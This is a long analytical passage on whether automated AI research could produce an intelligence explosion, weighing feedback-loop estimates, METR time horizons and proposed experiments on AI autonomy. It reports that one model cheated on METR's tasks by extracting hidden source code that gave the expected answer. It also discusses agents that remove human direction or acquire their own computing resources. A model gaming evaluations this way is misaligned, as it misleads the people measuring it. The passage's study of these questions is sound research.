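With 100 units of computing, automated researchers could improve the algorithms tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, without making the AI any more capable. There would be no feedback through AI capability until somebody added chips. Doubling the chips would then quadruple capability at once, because the better algorithms would already exist.

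Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reason not to assume this pattern will continue. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep getting larger. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for the same kind of algorithm. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible there, because the richest laboratories have had little reason to look.

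### Rounds that have to get shorter

Time also sets a limit, however many chips a laboratory has. Ord argues that economic models of an explosion neglect the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback process takes. A company has to finish a better AI model before that model can help build another, but most of the economic models treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped produce the next.

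Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, a capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, added together without end, come to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds, added together without end, exceed every finite level.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large each one is. If the second fails, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds.

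If the rounds last 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on, a million of them take only about 14 months, but the total time still grows without limit. Only finitely many rounds can therefore finish before any given date, so capability stays finite on every date even if each round multiplies it by an astronomical number. If the rounds shrink very slightly faster, with the nth lasting 1/n^1.01 months, infinitely many fit into about 101 months. Capability then becomes infinite even if the gains from successive rounds shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

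Ord's clearest illustration comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. Once computers double in speed, the researchers running on them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the infinite series of doublings takes 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

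| Round | Length of the round | Time left until year 4 when it ends | Computer speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 6 months | 8 times |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 1.4 days | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | about a million times |

By the twentieth round, the researchers would have to design a new computer, manufacture it and move onto it in two minutes. They might think fast enough to design it, but a factory couldn't make it that quickly.

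If instead no round can take less than three months, the first four rounds still end after 3.75 years, with computers 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed doubles every three months, so growth is only exponential. By the end of year 5, computers are 512 times as fast as at the start.

Larger gains from each round could keep the acceleration going despite the minimum. If successive three-month rounds multiply a capability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it grows about a thousandfold in the first year and reaches about 69 billion times its original level by the end of the second. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, and the time per doubling shrinks towards zero, because each round contains one more doubling than the last. The capability is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds can have taken place by then.

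Ord's theorem therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months. It does rule out an explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, unless rounds can become arbitrarily short.

Ord finds it plausible that once the rounds stop getting shorter, each one would improve AI by about the same percentage. Growth would then accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential, and level off as AI approached some ceiling. For the acceleration to last longer, each round would have to bring a larger percentage gain than the one before, which is less likely as ideas get harder to find.

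### More from the same chips and days

AI could ease the shortage of chips by learning to get more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a factor x. If researchers can reliably predict how a full-sized model will behave from an experiment a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed x allows more research, but the supply of chips still limits it. If each generation of AI were better at such predictions than the last, x would keep rising, and so would the limit.

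Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt how far this can go. An algorithm that helps only at scale looks unimpressive in a small test, and some might make a small model worse. A laboratory that chose its algorithms only by small tests would reject these algorithms. It could instead compare models at several small sizes and look for an advantage that grows with size, which is how Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's advantage. But this method works only if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

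Training can also become faster. Whitfill and Wu note that AlphaEvolve reduced the training time of a language model by 1%. Eth and Davidson consider AI systems that repeatedly speed up the training of their successors, which would shorten each generation. Ord expects this shortening to stop eventually at some minimum time.

A company also has to choose how to use such a gain. If training becomes ten times more efficient, it could shorten the round by training the same model in nine days instead of 90, or get a larger gain from the round by spending the same 90 days on a much more capable model. Competition for the best model has favoured long runs so far.

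Some rounds are already very short: an AI agent can rewrite the program around its own model in minutes or less. Ord gives a range from seconds for such changes to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. But the fast rounds change only a small part of the system, so he expects their improvements to run out soon if the model stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores on Polyglot fit this expectation.

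### Buying more chips

In another version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let revenue from AI add to the stock of chips. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn produce better AI. This feedback loop would work even if algorithms never improved, and it can strengthen the loop that runs through research.

They add up the strengths of the loops, scaled so that a total above 1 produces self-sustaining acceleration. In an invented example, suppose AI's help with algorithms contributes 0.7, revenue spent on training chips and data contributes 0.15, and revenue spent on chips for experiments and for running AI researchers contributes 0.2. The total is 1.05, so progress accelerates even though no loop would be enough alone. The outside inputs are still fixed here, because AI's own earnings pay for the additional chips.

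*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a general model of this kind. Research in one sector makes other sectors' research more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress produces a singularity within six years, assuming that AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

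This is the best reply to the argument from chips, because it accepts that chips matter. But the six-year figure comes from a simulation that its designers call simple, and Ord's theorem applies here too. New factories take years to build, and a literal singularity would require that time to shrink towards zero. The date is better read as the time by which the model predicts extremely fast growth and stops being realistic. Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors define "explosive" growth as faster than exponential, so it doesn't have to become infinite.

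The feedback loops that do most to relieve the shortage of chips are also the slowest. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates a roughly 50% chance that the software loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. If these estimates are right, a shortage of chips is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it.

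Money could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors, rather than customers, pay for most of what AI companies spend, so the loop depends on investors continuing to expect large profits. Spending on AI also can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local opposition.

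### What removing people would save

Ord attributes the accelerating phase of an explosion to automation that shortens the generation time towards machine speed. This suggests that full-process autonomy matters mainly because it removes the time spent waiting for people. How much time that saves depends on how long the other steps take.

Suppose a generation takes 100 days, of which 90 go on experiments and training and 10 on waiting for human decisions. Removing people from the process allows about 11% more generations a year. If faster training later cuts the 90 days to 5, each generation takes 15 days with people and 5 without them, so removing them triples the number of generations a year.

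The quality of the decisions matters too. Suppose each generation is 10% better than the last when people choose the research directions, but only 8% better when AI chooses them. The table shows how many times better AI becomes in a year.

| Time for the machine steps | People make the decisions | AI makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 5 days | 10 | 275 |

The laboratory does better to keep people and accept the delay when training is slow, but when training is fast, the extra generations far outweigh AI's poorer choices. Shortening each generation therefore becomes the main reason to remove people only once the machine steps are short or AI's decisions are as good as theirs. The first row is closer to present conditions, since training a new leading model takes roughly three months.

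## Whether today's feedback is strong enough

An explosion could stall because experiments are scarce, training is slow or AI makes poor research decisions. These obstacles all lower loop strength, so an estimate of loop strength accounts for them all. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from published data, holding the numbers of researchers and chips fixed and leaving out the slower feedback through revenue and investment.

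They multiply three factors:

1. the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
2. the response of research effort to AI capability
3. the response of AI capability to better algorithms

The product is above 1 exactly when loop strength is above 1, but the two are not generally equal. For example, if the direct elasticity of algorithmic progress is 0.3, a product of 0.5 corresponds to a loop strength of 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65.

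### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use an estimate that efficiency triples every year, so that training a language model to a given standard takes a third as much computing as it did the year before. Research effort combines researchers, computing for experiments and computing for running AI on research work, each weighted by its share of spending. They assume that it also triples every year, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The return is then ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, so efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

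The third factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Tripling the computing used to train a model adds about 7 points to its score. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling the efficiency of algorithms would add as much. This may overstate the gain for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, since many past algorithmic improvements helped only in larger training runs.

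There is almost no evidence on the second factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be to reach the threshold. It would have to be 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. At that level, a one-point gain in capability raises research effort by 15%, the extra research eventually makes algorithms 15% better, and the better algorithms add another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

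### The fourfold uplift

Claude Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The survey appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks.

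If research effort rose fourfold over 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087). The product of the three factors is then 0.56, so each point of progress leads to a little over half a point more. The table gives the same calculation for other uplifts.

| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Rise per point | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3% | 0.19 |
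| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true product below 0.56. The figure comes from staff's own estimates, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. When METR timed open-source programmers in early 2025, those using AI took 19% *longer*. METR (2026) reports a later experiment in which programmers from the first study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both results are consistent with no effect. METR warns that the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment left out some of the developers and tasks that might benefit most.

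A company's research effort depends on computing power for experiments as well as on its engineers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution to research matches that share, a fourfold increase in engineers' productivity multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6 (4^(1/3)), as shown in the first row of the table.

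Some evidence for a substantial uplift doesn't depend on surveys. Kwa (2026) starts from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, every standard economic model he tries implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and AI may well write longer code for the same job.

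### Naam's larger gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued in a guest post on an economics blog in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts today's feedback at a product of 0.1 to 0.2 on Cunningham and colleagues' scale, or 1.5% to 3% more research effort per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would have to be about 1.8 times stronger.

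One can reproduce Naam's range from spending rather than surveys, though he may have reached it another way. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under standard economic assumptions, the second factor is the product of two numbers. The first is the extra AI labour gained from one more index point on the same chips, which they put at 15% to 30%. The second is the share of research spending that goes on running AI to do research. If that share is 10%, one more point adds 1.5% to 3% to total research effort, which is 5 to 10 times too little.

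This method gives a larger gap because AI's contribution can't exceed its share of the budget. Making AI labour 30% better doesn't help much if AI labour is a tenth of what the company pays for. The fourfold figure, by contrast, comes from counting the whole rise in engineers' productivity as a rise in research effort.

Both numbers in this calculation are poorly supported. No company publishes the share of its research spending that goes on running AI, and the 15% to 30% figure comes from studies that Cunningham and colleagues consider out of date. The method also assumes that companies already spend the right amount on each research input. A company that had just discovered how useful its agents were would be spending too little on them, so the calculation would understate the feedback.

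OpenAI's spending suggests that this was happening in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company as saying that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so the share can't have been more than 1% at the start. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 a day by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year.

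Naam's most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes, both in July 2026 and over the first seven months of the year as a whole.

On METR's coding tasks, Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours. Naam extends that measure to newer models using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five points on the index. He estimates about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which are 16 and 44 times the 15 minutes at OpenAI.

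Naam acknowledges that the tasks aren't the same. Researchers may also hand over harder work as the models improve, which would keep the success rate flat. And a person may step in even when the model would have succeeded alone, because a few seconds of help can save an hour. The records are therefore weak evidence about the second factor, which is how much the models speed up research with people helping.

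### What a doubled pace implies

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. That was a reasonable reading of the models the public could use. The Epoch index was rising fast but steadily, and thezvi notes that one could argue Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend.

Results from Anthropic's unreleased models greatly strengthen the case that progress has sped up. In an independent assessment published in November 2026, METR measured the models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR was confident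 that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

A doubled pace can look like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, but weaker feedback can produce it too. Suppose that new staff and chips alone would add 10 points a year to the index. If the product of the three factors is 0.5, those 10 points lead to 5 more, which lead to 2.5 more, and so on, for a total of 20. Once growth has settled down, the pace in Cunningham and colleagues' model is

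pace = pace from outside inputs alone ÷ (1 − product)

The pace doubles and stays doubled as long as the outside inputs keep growing at the same rate. If they stopped growing, progress would slow. The total grows without limit only as the product approaches 1.

Applying the same formula to METR's finding gives a rough estimate of the feedback. If AI caused 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, the pace would have been 1.18 without it, so AI raised the pace 1.6-fold, which implies a product of about 0.38. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 around the 1.9 figure gives products from 0.18 to 0.53. The central estimate of 0.38 lies between Naam's estimate and Cunningham and colleagues', and even the top of the range is well below 1.

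This conversion assumes that growth had settled at its new rate, which is doubtful after one year. If AI's contribution was still building up, both the eventual pace and the product would be higher. If staff had started using agents they could have used earlier, part of the rise would be temporary. METR adds that the index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

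Anthropic's own published figures were lower than METR's 1.9. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which didn't establish a sustained doubling. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR attributes the gap between that and its own figure to the newer unreleased models in its data. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

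Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the assessment shows that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold set in its own safety policy. She may be right, but crossing that threshold wouldn't settle whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Forecasters had expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, which corresponds to a product of 0.13 to 0.23, close to Naam's range.

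The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Noahpinion reports that their model, like most of the others, implies that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. This fits a product below 1. Companies can speed up progress for as long as they keep increasing their spending, but the progress doesn't sustain itself.

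### Why Tadepalli's answer is different

Tadepalli found that the conditions for an explosion held in 49% of simulated draws, which looks much more favourable than a product of 0.56 or less. Much of the disagreement arises because the two estimates answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly AI has recently fed back into research while people were doing most of it. Tadepalli asks where the process would end up if recent trends continued until AI did nearly all the research.

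Both answers can follow from a single model. In Tadepalli's model, total research is human work plus AI work, as long as AI can do a large enough share of the tasks. If AI supplies a tenth of the total, making AI 1% more efficient raises total research by only 0.1%. At that stage, the efficiency return is therefore a tenth of its long-run value of 1.07, or about 0.11.

| AI's share of all research | Return on efficiency gains at that stage |
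|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.96 |
| Nearly all | 1.07 |

With these numbers, the feedback stays below the threshold until AI supplies about 93% of all research, which requires AI to be able to do at least that share of the tasks. A company could therefore measure weak feedback for years and still be heading toward an intelligence explosion.

The long-run figure is just as uncertain. The central estimates of both returns are above 1, but the lower of the two had a median of only 0.99 across the draws, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 2.21. Tadepalli also points out that the growth rates come from different periods. The efficiency data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff data mostly start in late 2022.

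The next table puts the estimates on one scale, where self-sustaining acceleration needs a value above 1.

| Estimate | Stage it describes | Value | Further strengthening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | 2026 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 to 10 times |
| METR's finding, converted | Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | 0.38 | 2.6 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2025 to 2026 | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Tadepalli | AI does nearly all research | 1.07 | none |

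The first three rows all put today's feedback below the threshold, though they depend on some of the same weak data. None shows how fast the feedback is rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to strengthen, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

### The numbers that would change the verdict

The result is very sensitive to the speed of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, an estimate that covers only a model's main training. They also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of building a model, and of 2.5-fold for main training at the largest scale. Keeping their other assumptions, the threshold moves as follows:

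| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a return of 9% per point would be enough, so anyone who accepts both the tenfold estimate and the fourfold uplift should conclude that acceleration is sustaining itself now. If the uplift in research effort was only twofold, the return would be 4%, and the feedback would be too weak even with tenfold progress in algorithms. The result depends just as much on how fast research effort grows. If running AI made up 10% of research spending and grew a hundredfold in a year while the other inputs tripled, research effort would grow more than fourfold. The return to research would then fall to 0.76, and the threshold would rise to 20%.

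The share of research spending that goes on running AI could also change the answer. If one index point is worth 30% more AI labour, the feedback reaches the threshold when that share is about half. If a point is worth only 15% more, even spending the whole budget on running AI wouldn't quite be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing their shares, as Cunningham and colleagues ask.

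The uplift from the newest models matters more than the average uplift since early 2025, because the feedback may have strengthened since then. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had really doubled between the two models, the feedback would be above the threshold as long as the models were less than 4.5 index points apart (ln 2 ÷ 0.154). METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. A timed experiment comparing two successive models on real research would be far more useful than either poll.

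The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that a sudden change is plausible because AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to outstanding within a few years by practising on problems with answers it could check. Once AI matches the best researchers, he expects each copy to do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it works ten times as fast and never stops. If he is right, the average return over the past 16 points is a poor guide to the next few. His comparison with mathematics is much weaker for choosing research directions, because no quick test can score those choices.

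METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the following 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't work out which of the three factors changed. In a November statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress.

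## How each proposed driver could be tested

AI companies could run experiments to resolve much of the uncertainty about the feedback. To test a proposed driver, a laboratory would raise one capability, hold the others and the supply of chips fixed, and measure how much research speeds up. It would then repeat the test on the next generation of AI, because a capability that speeds up research only once isn't a driver. Comparing successive released models is easier but less informative, since a new model is usually better than the last at nearly everything.

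### General intelligence

A developer could test the role of general intelligence by training two models with the same amount of computing, one on a broad mixture of material and the other mainly on programming and AI research. Both would then try to improve the training of a small third model. If the broad model found larger improvements, general intelligence would be a better candidate than specialized skill in programming and AI research. If the specialist did at least as well while remaining poor at law and history, general intelligence wouldn't be necessary. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

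The existing evidence is indirect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI has improved exponentially in several fields, though from very different starting levels. A single underlying ability could explain this shared trend, but so could larger training runs that improve many separate abilities at once, and the trend fits both equally well. A correlation between broad test scores and research skill therefore can't show which one drives progress.

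### Self-modification

The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment compared a system that could rewrite its improver with one that could not, which is the right way to test self-modification. Self-modification would count as a driver if the first system's lead kept growing over many generations. It would be unnecessary if a group of separate programs, none able to edit itself, improved just as fast with the same amount of computation.

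The published runs were too short to settle this. A fuller test would run longer and let the system change the code that trains its language model. Researchers would also have to re-test the best-scoring versions on new tasks, because a version will sometimes score best by chance.

### Task coverage and METR's time horizon

Task coverage is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. A laboratory could measure it by giving its best model a random sample of its staff's tasks every month. Coverage would count as a driver if, with the stock of chips held fixed, each increase sped up research enough to bring the next increase sooner. If coverage rose but research output barely changed, something else would be holding research back. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closest to such a measure, but it rates how the company uses AI rather than testing what AI can do.

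Outsiders mostly rely on the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. METR calculates it as follows:

1. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
2. Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
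3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

If t is the human time and h is the horizon, the curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is two hours and b is 1, a model would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

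Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so one more success among those five raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

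This made it impossible to give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
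|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

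Even a reliable time horizon would mix skill with autonomy. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. To complete a ten-hour task, a model needs the skill for every step and must also keep track of the work and recover from its mistakes without help. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If it never repairs a mistake, it completes the task in 36% of attempts. Either more skill at each step or better self-correction would lengthen its time horizon.

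One way to tell whether a model lacks autonomy or skill is to give it each step of a task separately. If it passes every step but fails the whole task, it lacks autonomy. If it fails the same step both alone and within the whole task, it lacks skill.

The horizon is also a rough guide to the growth of task coverage. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though none of the models had changed. The horizon's doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

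Developers could also raise their scores without improving AI research. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models stood in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's time horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

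### Research efficiency and the expenditure horizon

To measure research efficiency, researchers could give successive models the same research task on the same hardware and record how much computing time each needs to reach a fixed result. If that time halves more than once each time the total research ever done doubles, efficiency meets Tadepalli's condition for an explosion. The condition fails if the time halves less often, or only when better chips arrive.

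In a review of such measures, METR (2026) quotes McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks, and more reliably, rather than by becoming more efficient. This fits Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the bottleneck.

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a related measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent improves something at least as much as a person would with the same money. Agents tend to find the easy improvements cheaply and then stop finding more, while people keep making progress, so above some budget people do better.

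METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Two leading contributors estimated how long six of their improvements had taken. METR used their answers and an AI model's estimates for other entries to put the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time. Six AI models then worked from a record set in March 2026, at up to $10,000 per run.

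GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR remeasured them. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5%, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for roughly 60% of that reduction.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

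| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes the horizon for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. METR also included spending on chips in the agents' costs, where it made up most of the total, but counted only labour for the human contributors. The Decoder notes that the experiment left out newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

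The expenditure horizon measures what agents can do alone, so like the time horizon it mixes skill with autonomy. It also has no finite value once agents beat people at every budget. A better measure at that stage is the human cost of a fixed result divided by the AI's cost. If people need $5,000 for a result that one model reaches for $1,000 and its successor for $500, the ratio rises from 5 to 10.

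In the human data, each 1% gain took people about the same amount of work as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's formula, that implies a β near 0, meaning that ideas were hardly getting harder to find. If AI research as a whole behaved this way, a software explosion would be much easier. METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range, and estimates of human time from memory or from code are rough.

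### Research judgement

A test of judgement should change who or what chooses the experiments while keeping the engineering the same. A laboratory could let experienced researchers, junior researchers and an AI model each choose 20 experiments from the same long list, then have identical agents run them all. If the experienced researchers' choices led to several times as much progress as the others, judgement would matter greatly. If all three sets did about equally well, or if running five times as many small experiments made up for poor choices, it would matter little.

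NanoGPT suggests that ideas can be scarce even where experiments need little compute. One of two contributors told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, largely permutations of a few settings.

Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgement to METR's tests in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are consistent with the rejection of papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, but neither shows how much AI research would speed up if models had better judgement.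 Quick ratings by experts can also mislead, so it would be better to judge models' choices by their results.

### A direct test of autonomy

Most existing measures compare different models, so autonomy and skill change together. A direct test would give the same model the same computing budget and vary only the amount of human direction. A laboratory could assign a set of research problems at random to four arrangements:

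- **No direction:** the agents receive the problem, the budget and a deadline.
- **Weekly direction:** a researcher reads their progress once a week and may redirect them.
- **Approval:** a researcher reviews every large experiment before it runs and may change it.
- **Delay only:** the agents wait as long as they would for approval but receive no advice.

The delay-only group shows how much is lost by waiting. If the approval group does better, the difference is the value of the advice. Experts who don't know which arrangement produced which result would score the output, and the laboratory would repeat the experiment with each new model.

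Suppose the scores, with invented numbers, came out like this:

| Arrangement | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direction | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Weekly direction | 30 | 70 | 150 |
| Approval | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Suppose human direction and approval quadruple the first model's output but halve the third's. Output grows fourfold from one model to the next without them, but only by half and then by a third with them. This would support the view that human involvement eventually limits the process. If output instead doubled with each model under every arrangement, human direction would affect how much each model produces but not how fast output grows, and autonomy wouldn't be decisive.

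No published experiment appears to have run the direction test, comparing AI agents that people direct with agents left to work alone. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents almost no human direction but had no directed group for comparison. METR suggests comparing people with and without AI, which it calls "very informative" but difficult to organise. That experiment would measure how much AI helps people, rather than how much human direction helps AI.

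The result could depend on who directs the agents, because a brilliant adviser might supply the decisive idea, and the test would then measure the adviser's skill. The agents also need to know their budget and the rules in advance, because a sensible plan for one day differs from one for a week. Higher output doesn't prove stronger feedback unless the results improve the next model.

This design tests task autonomy. A test of full-process autonomy would have agents carry out every step of building a successor, which would then build the next one. Researchers would count the human interventions in each generation to see whether the process was becoming independent, and measure whether each successor was more capable than the last. Using small models would make the test affordable, but success with them might not carry over to large ones.

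A sealed simulation could test goal and resource autonomy. One group of agents would choose its own targets and earn simulated money to buy computing power, while another would receive a target and the same amount of computing power from its owner. If the first group didn't improve AI faster, choosing targets and earning money would add nothing to the feedback. RepliBench covered only the ability to obtain resources.

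### Randomising AI and computing power

A randomised trial could also measure the feedback without testing autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues call for a trial that measures the effect of additional AI capability on researchers' productivity. A company could randomly assign each of its research teams one of two successive models. If the models were five points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the newer one would have to roughly double research effort to reach the threshold of 15% per point. Nobody would have to work without AI, which should make the trial easier to staff. But a trial lasting a few weeks might miss gains that appear only after teams reorganise around the new model.

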